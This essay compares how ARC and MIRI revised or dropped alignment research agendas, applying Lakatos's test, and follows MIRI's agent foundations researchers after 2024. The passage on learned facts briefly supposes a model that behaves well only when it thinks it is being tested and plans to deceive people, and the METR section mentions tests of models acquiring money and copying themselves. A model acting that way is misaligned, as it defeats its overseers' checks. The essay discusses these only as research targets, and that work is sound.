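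These pressures are plausible, but from outside, lock-in looks much like the stubbornness that Kitcher thought a field needs. Du Toit defended continental drift and Priestley defended phlogiston against the majority for years. In hindsight it is easy to say that Priestley was the one who should have stopped, but an institute's leaders need a test they can use before they know how the work will turn out.

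### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge whether a research program is making progress in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). In his account, the members of a program share a "hard core" of assumptions that they refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they change when something goes wrong. Lakatos accepted such changes. He called a program progressive if its revisions predict something new and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away known failures.

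Astronomers in the 1840s knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course, and each calculated where it should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of Le Verrier's position. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Both of Le Verrier's revisions seemed reasonable when he made them, and astronomers could tell which was right only by searching for the planets.

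Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating program. He thought a scientist could rationally stay with one in case it recovered, provided they admitted how badly it was doing. He also thought journals could refuse its papers and foundations could refuse to fund it. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic, replied that a standard with no time limit never requires anyone to stop. This is a serious weakness for a director who has to decide whether to renew salaries.

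The test also needs adjusting for ARC and MIRI, whose researchers mostly predict what they will be able to prove or build. A revision counts in an agenda's favor if it leads to a result that the researchers said in advance should be possible and that other methods didn't produce. It counts against the agenda if its main effect is to make failure harder to recognize.

### What ARC changed between 2021 and 2026

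The hard core of ARC's agenda is the no-coincidence principle and the hope that an algorithm can find the explanation of a network's behavior while the network trains, using a practical amount of compute. ARC has changed almost everything else in the agenda at least once.

| Period | ARC's main aim | Who led ARC |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Get a model to report what it knows | Paul Christiano |
| 2022–2023 | Find a general formal account of heuristic arguments | Christiano |
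| 2024 | Explain small trained networks, and use explanations to detect anomalies and estimate rare outputs | Christiano, then Jacob Hilton |
| 2025 | Estimate a network's outputs at least as well as random sampling does | Hilton |
| 2026 | Extend those estimates from random networks to trained ones | Hilton, then Christiano |

Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to evaluate advanced AI models. Under Hilton, ARC made it a primary goal to explain small networks that do exact tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

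Matolcsi, who was there at the time, compared the effort to building a bridge across the Atlantic. Some colleagues were laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks. Others were laying the road in New York by working out how to use heuristic explanations once they had them, although nobody knew what the explanations would look like. He added that other team members were less pessimistic about the gap.

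The 2025 goal gave people at both ends a definite target. ARC had previously wanted its estimator to give sensible answers in light of whatever arguments it received, but nobody could say exactly when it had failed. Now ARC could compare the estimator with random sampling, which has a known error for any given amount of computing time. In *ARC progress update*, Eric Neyman wrote that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022, and he credited most of it to the new goal.

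By Lakatos's standard, this was a progressive revision. ARC said that its kind of estimator should at least match sampling, then built one that far outperformed sampling on wide random networks. ARC could have failed publicly, as it did for a while on other random problems.

However, ARC set aside harder aims at about the same time. Mechanistic anomaly detection is mostly on hold, and Matolcsi says that ARC also put off its attempt to create a formal language for all heuristic arguments. Any research group can improve its record by moving to easier questions. The presumption of independence should also work best on random networks, since training hasn't yet given them any structure. ARC could succeed there even if nobody can find an explanation for trained networks.

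Researchers still don't know how to turn structure into a better estimate. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center said in 2026 that the team didn't fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type. Its best guess was that an explanation should be some kind of compressed description.

The game-playing system AlphaZero shows why that is difficult. It learned entirely by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a list of random numbers can reproduce the network exactly. But running that program repeats the whole training process. A useful explanation might need a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. The researcher called these ideas half-baked and said toy examples would be a huge win, while "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

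An old mathematical problem tests ARC's hard core more directly. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size that is a multiple of four, but nobody has proved it. If they're right, and the no-coincidence principle is too, there should be a fairly simple reason why these matrices exist.

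The crudest heuristic argument supports the opposite conclusion. There are 2²⁵⁶ ways to fill a 16-by-16 grid with 1s and −1s, and two random rows agree in exactly half their positions about 20% of the time. If the 120 pairs of rows were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of that size would be about one 60-millionth, but in fact there are many. For sizes that are powers of two, the explanation is an easy construction that combines four copies of a smaller matrix, with one copy's signs reversed.

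Matolcsi and his colleagues looked for a comparably simple argument that covers every multiple of four and couldn't find one. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. Matolcsi called this an awkward commitment for an alignment agenda. The failed search doesn't refute the no-coincidence principle, because the principle sets no deadline for finding an explanation.

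### The dispute over facts that a network learns

Matolcsi's main objection was about facts that a network copies from its training data. GPT-2, an early language model, continues the word "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would have to cover the 2008 election and the history that led to it, but the network contains only the brute fact that one word usually follows the other.

ARC can't accept every regularity as a brute fact, though. A dangerous model might behave well whenever it thinks somebody is testing it. If ARC's algorithm recorded "the model behaves well when asked to" as another brute fact about the data, ARC would miss what it wants to find. Matolcsi thought ARC needed a way to separate harmless facts from dangerous ones and didn't have one.

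At the time, ARC hoped to solve this with an automatic scoring rule that would reward the algorithm for explaining what mattered most. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could write such a rule. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two facts are connected. Deriving both from gravity would usually count as a better explanation. But an algorithm rewarded for finding it might use up its computing budget rediscovering physics that the model hasn't learned, and never reach the part of the network that produces plans to deceive people.

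Hilton first replied that ARC could set a more modest goal, developing a theory of heuristic explanations that worked convincingly on neural networks, and expect the theory to be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this theory would have to account for learned facts unless ARC explained its networks one at a time.

Hilton then considered a way around the problem. ARC could define a catastrophe mathematically, as whatever a particular detector network labels catastrophic, and use a second network to generate the inputs. Every question about the model would then be a question about computation. But developers would have to train the second network on real data, so ARC would need to explain what that network had learned. Hilton conceded that no realistic use of ARC's work could avoid learned facts, but he still thought ARC should mostly solve the purely mathematical part first,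 after which the rest would become more concrete.

Christiano changed ARC's plan in a 2026 reply. ARC now wants one explanation of everything that training built into the network, and expects it to be about as large as the network. It no longer expects its algorithm to choose which parts of a computation deserve an explanation. The explanation leaves out details with no structure behind them, because the estimator can work them out when needed.

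An example from the Alignment Research Center shows the difference. A circuit takes 100 bits as input, but only the first 10 affect its output. It outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those 10 bits, for no particular reason. The explanation should state that only 10 bits matter but leave out the 49%, which the estimator can find by checking all 1,024 settings.

Christiano says ARC used to think of "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a possible brute fact in a chess-playing network. Now ARC would have to calculate from the network's parameters how much losing a queen reduces the network's chance of winning against a given opponent, and do so more accurately than someone could by playing out many games. Chess doesn't depend on facts about the outside world, so ARC couldn't use such facts to explain a failure.

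Real data still contains brute facts, and ARC plans to prefer the simplest set of them from which it can derive the rest of the model's behavior. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", for example, takes up very few of a model's parameters. But Christiano argues that "this model always behaves well when asked to" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no reasonable learning method would treat it as a brute fact about the world.

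This is a good answer to the difficulty of drawing a line. It also removes the worry about the Moon, since the algorithm would no longer get credit for finding connections that the network hadn't made. The drawback is that the plan becomes much more ambitious, as Christiano acknowledges. Under Lakatos's test, it counts in the revision's favor that ARC now claims more, because revisions that only protect an agenda usually reduce what it claims. None of the new claims has come true yet for a network of any size.

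ARC has also done little to test the part about real data. The researcher who described its unsolved problems gave a simple case in which the inputs come from a bell curve with a known width (standard deviation) and an unknown center. Samples give an estimate of the center, and the rest is calculation. If the standard deviation is 1, the center is 0.5 and the network just squares its input, averaging the network's output on T samples gives an expected squared error of 3/T. Estimating the center first and then calculating the average output reduces the error to about 1/T. This method requires knowing in advance what kind of curve the inputs follow, and nobody knows that for human conversation.

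ARC allows sampling here because training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. That assumption seems right for the laws of physics or people's homework questions. It is less safe when much of the data comes from other AI systems.

Two of Matolcsi's other objections largely stand. One is that an AI system might build a second system or hire people to do its work, and an explanation of the first system wouldn't guarantee that the second was safe. Christiano agrees, and says ARC is only trying to align systems of the current kind. The other is that ARC's algorithm has to track a network's training from the start, but a company might keep adapting a base model it trained years earlier. ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new one.

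### How much depends on one person

Christiano proposed ARC's central ideas, and when he returned in the summer of 2026 he took charge of deciding whether they are working. He is an obvious choice, since hardly anyone understands the agenda better. But a field that depends heavily on one person can become harder for others to change.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the small fields of 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier work and wrote a disproportionate share of the papers that later became highly cited.

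Few of the dead scientists had formally controlled grants or journals, so they hadn't usually been blocking anyone. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader on the leader's own subject. They stayed away more often where the field was close-knit or where the leader's collaborators controlled its resources.

ARC's field is extremely close-knit. Matolcsi's wish to get Christiano's ideas exactly right before writing about them was a mild form of the same deference. But the biomedical fields had many outsiders with their own laboratories and grants. If Christiano left ARC for good, no comparable outsiders would be waiting to enter the field, and the agenda might end.

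During Christiano's two years away, ARC kept to the agenda and settled on its most productive goal. This is slight evidence that it doesn't need him in charge every day, and perhaps that a change of leader helped. However, a post ARC published before his return listed him among the people who had done the work it described. Since returning, he has spent one day a week advising the government body he left ARC to join, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

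### MIRI's changes of plan

MIRI has abandoned so many plans that the charge of lock-in seems misplaced. Its founders originally meant to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Around 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky decided that greater intelligence wouldn't make an AI system moral, and MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012, it mainly tried to build communities of people who cared about the risks from smarter-than-human AI.

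MIRI (2013) announced a move away from public outreach and toward mathematics, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do outreach with a prestige that MIRI couldn't match. Research on AI strategy needed people who were hard to find and relied on many assumptions that academics didn't share, but any mathematician with the right background could take an interest in a clear problem. Timothy Gowers, for example, had commented on a draft of one of MIRI's results within hours. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one participant said that MIRI needed to start making technical progress because nobody else would.

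MIRI tried this plan cheaply before committing to it. After a workshop with four participants produced a new kind of probabilistic logic in November 2012, MIRI planned more workshops at about $5,000 each before deciding whether to hire mathematicians. In a later update, MIRI declared the new focus "tested and validated" and ready to grow. The workshops were a sensible experiment, but MIRI judged the result itself, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers were much less impressed in 2016.

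In 2017 MIRI changed its priorities again because its senior staff now thought that AI as capable as people might arrive sooner than they had expected. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* gave several reasons, including how easily AlphaGo, a program built largely from existing techniques, had beaten top human players at Go. MIRI started some exploratory research that it would keep private, and planned to decide that autumn how much more to invest in it.

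This became the software research for which MIRI adopted its secrecy policy. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced the policy and was optimistic about the research: "none of us expect this research to die soon". A year later, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the project had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

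Outsiders can't apply Lakatos's test to research they have never seen. The test also doesn't measure speed, which was one of Soares's reasons for losing hope. An agenda's predictions can keep succeeding even if the work is too slow to finish before AI systems that need aligning arrive. Soares couldn't say whether the team had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, and he still had some hope in the theory. Naming a result in advance might have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

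MIRI gave up its main project less than four years after starting it, without having a better one ready. That is quick for a research organization and shows little sign of lock-in. Working conditions may have helped, since many of the researchers spent 2020 living and working together in fairly rural areas because of the pandemic. MIRI credited this with shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction.

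Agent foundations research was MIRI's main plan from 2013 to 2017. The team then continued alongside the software project and outlasted it. In 2020, while the leaders were losing hope in their own work, Scott Garrabrant published a theory in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one describes the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a way to reason when none of the possibilities under consideration is exactly true.

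A MIRI employee later described the rule that allowed this. MIRI would make sure somebody funded any idea that lacked money and offered even a tiny scrap of hope, but would focus the whole organization only on an idea that offered a significant amount. Agent foundations met the lower standard, and MIRI kept the team at the same size in 2021 and 2022. This policy matches Kitcher's argument that a few people should stay on a less promising approach, and it protected the team for several years. But the team's survival depended on leaders who had stopped treating its work as their best hope, and MIRI parted with the team in 2024.

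It is harder to say whether the team itself was locked into its agenda. Logical induction was new and important, and later work opened further questions. But MIRI increasingly described its goal as becoming less confused, and admitted in 2018 that for the moment people had to recognize this mostly through abstract arguments. Such a goal is harder to check than proving a theorem by a stated date, because a team can nearly always claim to be less confused than it was a year earlier.

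### What a useful milestone looks like

MIRI did make public predictions about its research for several years. Soares, and later Garrabrant, forecast how much progress it would make on each problem, from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and then graded what happened. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* includes these results, with the forecast before each arrow and the grade after it:

| Problem | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
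|---|---|---|---|
| Giving probabilities to mathematical claims, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Trusting a more capable successor | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Making systems that tolerate their designers' mistakes | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Telling a system what people value | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Eight of the 15 forecasts matched the grade exactly, and the misses went in both directions, so MIRI wasn't simply flattering itself. It was also unusually candid in pointing out that its new categories made the 2016 forecasts look better than they were, by combining a problem that had gone unexpectedly well with two that had gone badly.

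MIRI still couldn't have learned from the grades that it should stop. It awarded them itself, and no particular score would have led to a change of plan. The grades also left out research that MIRI didn't expect to publish soon, which from 2017 included much of its most important new project.

A milestone is useful if a sound agenda would probably pass it and an unsound one probably wouldn't. If 100 out of 1,000 agendas are sound, each has a 10% chance of being sound before it is tested. The table uses invented pass rates for two tests.

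| Test | Sound agendas that pass | Unsound agendas that pass | Chance of being sound after a pass | Chance of being sound after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 70 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 44% | 4% |
| Easy | 95 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 12% | 3% |

Of the 160 agendas that pass the demanding test, 70 (44%) are sound. Of the 815 that pass the easy test, only 95 (12%) are sound, barely more than the original 10%. Failing the easy test is a bad sign, but fewer than one agenda in five fails it. An institute that sets itself easy tests can therefore announce repeated successes while learning almost nothing about whether its plan will work.

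The leaders also have to choose the test before they see the results. Suppose an institute tries five independent tests, each as demanding as the one in the table, and reports only that it passed at least one. An unsound agenda has a 41% chance of passing at least one, and a sound agenda is almost certain to. Someone who hears the report should put the chance that the agenda is sound at about 21%, less than half of what passing a single test chosen in advance would justify.

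Even a good test can be wrong. The demanding test fails 30 of the 100 sound agendas, and a director who closed an institute after every miss would lose all 30. After one miss, an agenda still has a 4% chance of being sound, and a few researchers might still be worth paying if their approach would work where others fail. The director could sensibly shrink the team and test again. A second independent miss would reduce the chance to about 1%.

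ARC's success with random networks probably falls between the two tests. Other researchers hadn't beaten sampling in this way, so the result was hard to get. But an agenda that was hopeless for trained networks might well have produced it. Matching sampling on the largest AlgoZoo network that ARC has studied closely would be much better evidence, because that network's structure came from training.

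When Christiano returned, he wrote that if ARC does fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6–12 months, or by about the middle of 2027. He gave ARC roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, so he thought it would probably fall short of them and might learn this early. This is more than most research leaders offer, but it isn't yet a milestone because he didn't say which result, if missing by then, would show that ARC had failed.

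Only a few months of that period had passed by early October 2026, and ARC's main successes were still with random networks. The contest that ARC runs with AIcrowd also uses random networks, so even an excellent entry would provide little evidence about trained ones.

Christiano and Matolcsi nearly agree on what would test the plan. Christiano thinks that if it fails, it will probably fail on networks in purely computational settings, where facts about the outside world don't complicate matters. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that he would be extremely impressed and surprised by one method that could explain several small networks doing different exact tasks. He would be less impressed by an explanation of only one task, such as finding the second-largest number, which is the task in all three AlgoZoo networks that ARC has studied closely.

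## What happens to researchers when the institute changes direction

MIRI employed an agent foundations team for about a decade and stopped in June 2024. At the time, it had more than two years of funding in reserve and was hiring for other work.

### How MIRI reached its decision

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, became its chief executive in late 2023 and published a new strategy in January 2024. MIRI's main goals would now be bringing about an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI and explaining the danger to the public. It would still pay for research, but probably as a lower priority.

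Two things had changed the minds of MIRI's leaders over the previous year. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of them more than they had expected, which made them less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. Politicians and the public also took the danger more seriously than the leaders had expected. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

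According to a footnote to the strategy, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to find ways to make people smarter, for example by running copies of human brains on computers, and then let the smarter people work out alignment. This was worse news for agent foundations than the strategy itself, because they had set up the team and sponsored it inside MIRI.

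Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities in another footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She suggested, among other things, using the organization's experience in agent foundations to produce theory that could support safety standards, which would have given the team a new purpose that fitted the policy work.

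Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its research programs and expanding the research team. In April, Harlan Stewart wrote in MIRI's newsletter that it was still supporting various technical programs. He also announced a new team for technical AI governance, which would study the technical side of regulation. The team had two members and hoped to have between five and eight by the end of the year.

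The researchers had more warning than the public. Demski later said that MIRI's decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

MIRI's newsletter announced that the team would leave at the end of June and its members would continue as independent researchers. AI had advanced rapidly, and MIRI said Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI called the team's work "stellar", so its stated reason was timing rather than the quality of the mathematics.

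MIRI's researchers disagreed about how much time was left. In a poll in the fall of 2023, most of them estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median estimate was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one person at 52. The team had gone from a new research program in 2013 to logical induction in 2016, so nine years might be enough for a few more results of that size. It seems much less likely to be enough time to turn such results into a method that AI developers could use.

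The leaders had considered two ways to keep the team. They could have given it a new focus, which would have saved the jobs but probably not the agenda. Or they could have made it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with restricted funding. MIRI already had this kind of arrangement with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. A table of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $162,000 and $179,000 to MIRI for general support of AI Impacts.

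Under the same arrangement, the theorists could have kept their agenda and their legal home but would have had to raise their own money. MIRI did not explain why it turned this down. Sponsorship takes some staff time, and a charity remains responsible for how a sponsored group spends donations. Sponsorship would also have kept the two organizations publicly linked just as MIRI was taking up a controversial political position.

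One reader of the announcement thought separation could help both sides, because MIRI could take more risks in its advocacy and the researchers could approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but dropped it after talking with the team. This reader now thought the researchers would be better off in an organization of their own, where they controlled the budget and the agenda, than in one whose leaders had no hope for their work. That is a good argument for independence, but no such organization existed yet.

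### Whether a pause needs research to fill it

MIRI wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and a halt is useful mainly because it gives people time to do something else. A reader therefore asked why MIRI wouldn't at least sponsor research on problems that people would have to solve during the halt. The reader argued that even if MIRI was relying on smarter people to solve them eventually, those people should have as much earlier work as possible to build on.

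Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that he expected it to sponsor more kinds in the future. He considered agent foundations research net-positive, but said MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves. He said MIRI was open to alignment projects that would be valuable with or without a pause, if they looked promising and suited the organization.

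His reply accepts that a pause needs research and denies only that this research deserved MIRI's support. It would be more convincing if outsiders could see what MIRI funded instead. Later in 2024, a member of the communications team told a forum user called Roko, who had asked about MIRI's activities, that alignment research continued, "though much less than before". In 2026 a former manager of that team wrote that MIRI had never stopped such research, because a halt would not last forever and the world would eventually need a technical solution. The former manager, who had by then left MIRI on good terms and become a full-time alignment researcher, declined to say how many people at MIRI were working on one.

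Another participant in the 2024 discussion proposed maximizing the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of useful alignment discoveries. The disagreement is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a charity can pay five theorists for four years or spend the same money on a campaign for a ten-year pause. The theorists would provide 20 researcher-years, while a ten-year pause would give a field of 620 people another 6,200. The campaign would therefore do more good if it raised the chance of a pause by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

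But that calculation assumes every safety researcher is equally useful, and MIRI doesn't think so. In its January strategy, MIRI described the field as mostly working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or assuming those difficulties away. If only 30 of the 620 people were working on the right problems, the pause would add 300 useful researcher-years, and the campaign would have to raise the chance of a pause by almost seven percentage points. An institute with a low opinion of everyone else's research therefore has a reason to keep its own theorists, provided it still thinks their work is useful, which Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt.

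The charity also doesn't lose all 20 researcher-years if other donors take over the salaries. A ten-year pause might also attract many new researchers, though they would need experienced people to teach them. On balance, the reader's objection is a strong argument for fiscal sponsorship, which would have cost MIRI little money and kept the group together. It is a weaker argument for paying the team from MIRI's general funds, because an organization can believe a subject matters and still have a better use for its next million dollars.

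MIRI (2024) stated its position more starkly in December, when it said an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments made an effort to suspend frontier AI research. People who believe this will find it hard to justify a project whose benefits might arrive in 20 years.

### Where the researchers went

A little over a month after losing his job at MIRI, Abram Demski wrote that he had not yet secured funding. He had been applying for grants and looking for work, but was now mostly taking a break from worrying about money so that he could think about research again. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that he should keep doing roughly what he had been doing.

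Demski opened a page on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly. He didn't expect it to become his main income, but he liked the idea of many people paying for work they liked better than regularly justifying himself in grant applications. One supporter chose the $50 tier partly because it was the highest available. A reader urged him to add a tier at $10,000 a month, which would cover a full salary, and Demski accepted the argument. After somebody promptly signed up for a $500 tier, the same reader again suggested a higher one.

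That $120,000 salary would require 20 people giving $500 a month, or 200 giving $50. A popular writer might find that many supporters, but few people can follow the mathematics of self-trust. The readers also pointed out that Americans could not deduct Patreon payments from their taxes, and suggested that Demski also raise money on Manifund, a website where donors can fund individual projects through charitable gifts. He had never needed to arrange tax-deductible funding himself while he worked for a charity.

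He eventually found enough grants and donations to pay for his research in 2025 and 2026, and by January 2026 he was asking for contributions toward 2027. He also took on some of the teaching that an institute would normally do. In the spring of 2025 he supervised four people through AI Safety Camp, a program for newcomers, and kept up the weekly meetings afterwards. For the summer of 2026 he agreed to mentor at MATS, a larger training program. He had also planned to publish recordings of his meetings, but he disliked listening to himself and fell behind with the editing, which an institute might have given to somebody else.

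Less public information is available about the others. Sam Eisenstat kept working on his theory of concepts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* lists a project called Eisenstat Research Directions, with two figures for further funding, $70,000 and $130,000. It lists two charities to receive the money: MIRI, and Ashgro, which also receives grants for other small groups. MIRI may therefore have helped with the transition, or the application may date from before he left.

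By 2025, the Shallow Review listed Eisenstat under *Natural abstractions*, beside John Wentworth and two others who study how minds form concepts. He had kept his subject and become part of a neighboring agenda. A theory of concepts fits into another agenda more easily than most of what MIRI's team studied.

Scott Garrabrant was the only member MIRI named in its announcement. It isn't clear who paid him over the next two years, or whether he worked on agent foundations throughout.

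Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also co-wrote *Logical Induction*, changed fields. According to *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, he spent seven years at MIRI and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic engineering of human embryos, eggs or sperm. He describes his work as human intelligence enhancement and says his aim is still to reduce the risk from AI. It's not clear whether he was on the team when MIRI closed it. His move is consistent with Soares and Yudkowsky's view that smarter people should solve alignment, so he may have changed his mind about the best plan rather than just lost funding for the old one.

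The person who had dropped the open letter tried to help the group find a fiscal sponsor and form an organization. After a few weeks, this looked possible for most of the individuals, but the team had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda. One person in the discussion thought the group shouldn't try too hard to agree on an agenda, since people might do better work by following their own ideas. That may be right about the research, but donors find it easier to support a group that can explain its plans. AFFINE, which applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, raised only fairly small amounts.

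This changed in 2026, when Resolution, a new nonprofit that the alignment institute Timaeus had joined, hired an agent foundations team. Jeremy Gillen announced the team in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. The other members are Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen too had worked at MIRI, on the project that Soares mentored. The team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

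The team intends to continue research in the spirit of MIRI's old team. One of its current projects builds on Eisenstat's theory of concepts, another builds on Demski's work on trust, and a third is a search for better foundations for game theory. The agenda has therefore survived, along with much of the group that pursued it.

Gillen agrees with much of what MIRI's leaders said in 2024. He thinks agent foundations, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to work on delaying or stopping the race. He still sees value in gradually building the knowledge that alignment will need. The researchers and their old employer apparently disagree less about how likely the work is to help than about whether to continue it.

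Resolution offers researchers a good deal of protection for now. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Thread 445* reports that Resolution raised $160 million in its first couple of months and was approaching 30 staff. The money came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose advisers were mostly unimpressed by MIRI's papers in 2016. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

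The same people could lose their employer again. Resolution gives its research directors substantial autonomy, but they report to Geoffrey Irving, one of its founders, and it has said that its research areas aren't fixed. It also expects much of its progress to come from automated research, so it could drop a subject that AI systems turn out to be bad at. Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help his team. He was also worried that work on automation might make AI more capable, and he asked readers not to take the team's arrival as an endorsement of everything else at Resolution.

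MIRI's leaders could not have foreseen this outcome, because Resolution began two years after they closed the team. In between, the agenda depended on separate grants and on a few experienced people being willing to live with an uncertain income. If Demski had taken a job at an AI company in 2024, as he could reasonably have done, there might have been no group to reunite.

### Why METR left ARC more easily

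ARC had parted with its evaluations team, ARC Evals, less than a year earlier. The team tested whether AI models could do dangerous things such as acquire money and copy themselves to new computers, and it had examined GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release. In September 2023 it announced that it would become a separate nonprofit, and in December it took the name METR. Beth Barnes continued to lead the team.

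Nobody at ARC had given up on testing models. The two teams wanted to prevent the same kind of disaster, but a theorist working on heuristic estimators and an engineer testing a chatbot didn't need much day-to-day help from each other. Both teams were growing when they separated, and they later shared an office. Separating under those conditions takes much less goodwill than separating after a loss of confidence.

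| | MIRI's agent foundations team, 2024 | ARC Evals, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for leaving | Leaders no longer expected results in time | The team had grown and did different work from ARC's theorists |
| Notice | Months of internal discussion, with a public announcement shortly before the team left | A public plan about three months before the new name |
| Income | Separate grants and donations, where anything is known | Donations to the new organization |
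| Legal home | None in common until some members joined Resolution in 2026 | Its own nonprofit |
| Continuity of the team | Members dispersed, and at least three reunited two years later | The team stayed together under the same leader |
| Survival of the agenda | Continued with less support, then found a new employer | Continued without a break |

The most important difference was probably that people outside ARC wanted METR's work. AI companies needed somebody credible to test their models, and governments were beginning to ask for such tests. A donor could support METR without having an opinion on ARC's theory, and could see within months whether it was producing anything. Agent foundations research had no comparable outside demand, and its results might take a decade to matter.

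METR also had a leader who could make decisions for the group. MIRI's team had relied on Soares and Yudkowsky as its sponsors, and once they withdrew, its members had to decide who would speak for the team and negotiate with donors. This difficulty is common in theoretical research, where good people often choose a small institute because they don't want to manage anyone.

If ARC had closed its theory team in 2023 and kept the evaluations team, the theorists would probably have had much the same trouble as Demski, so the comparison doesn't show that MIRI handled its parting badly. An institute can part with a team more gently when the team's work is popular, but popular work also least needs an institute's protection.

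### Why theorists have few other employers

In economics, a worker's outside option is the best alternative they could get by leaving their job. For a specialist in a neglected agenda, this depends heavily on the number of possible employers. Suppose a machine learning engineer can apply to ten organizations and has an independent 20% chance of an offer from each. The engineer has an 89% chance of getting at least one offer. With only two organizations to apply to and the same chance at each, a theorist's chance is 36%.

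The closure may lower the theorist's chances further. When MIRI stops funding agent foundations, a donor may well conclude that the people who knew the work best no longer believe in it. Companies don't usually conclude that engineers are bad at their jobs because their employer dropped a product. If the closure halves the theorist's chance at each organization, the chance of getting at least one offer falls to 19%.

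One participant in an online discussion argued that MIRI's leaders had plenty of savings and long experience with agent foundations, so their refusal to fund more of it should count as evidence against it. Another agreed that the work MIRI had been funding would probably yield few useful results, but thought it a mistake to extend this judgment to all of agent foundations, and was still optimistic about natural abstractions. MIRI's decision is evidence about its own team's approach, but only weak evidence about theories that other people developed from different starting points, and a donor in a hurry may miss this distinction.

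Researchers from a secretive institute also can't show a new employer the work they weren't allowed to publish. MIRI's agent foundations team was better placed than its software researchers because it had published much of its best mathematics. Even so, a hiring committee can count papers much more easily than it can judge whether someone spent three years coming to understand a problem better.

A mathematician who leaves one of these institutes can usually find work writing software, teaching, or doing research at an AI company, often for more money. Their knowledge of the agenda itself is harder to sell. Peter Barnett, who had worked with Gillen on Soares's project, stayed at MIRI but gave up the research to join its technical governance team. Demski continued his research after losing his job. Either choice can be sensible for an individual, but an agenda with fewer than ten people may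 not survive if most of them choose as Barnett did.

When a single organization becomes the main employer in a subject, its hiring decisions also matter more. In 2026 another researcher described signing an offer from Resolution for a senior post in agent foundations. Resolution later withdrew it because its leaders worried that hiring someone with this researcher's public political opinions so early would make it harder to recruit others. That may be a reasonable concern for a new organization. But an agent foundations researcher who lost an offer would have very few other places to apply, while a machine learning engineer would have dozens.

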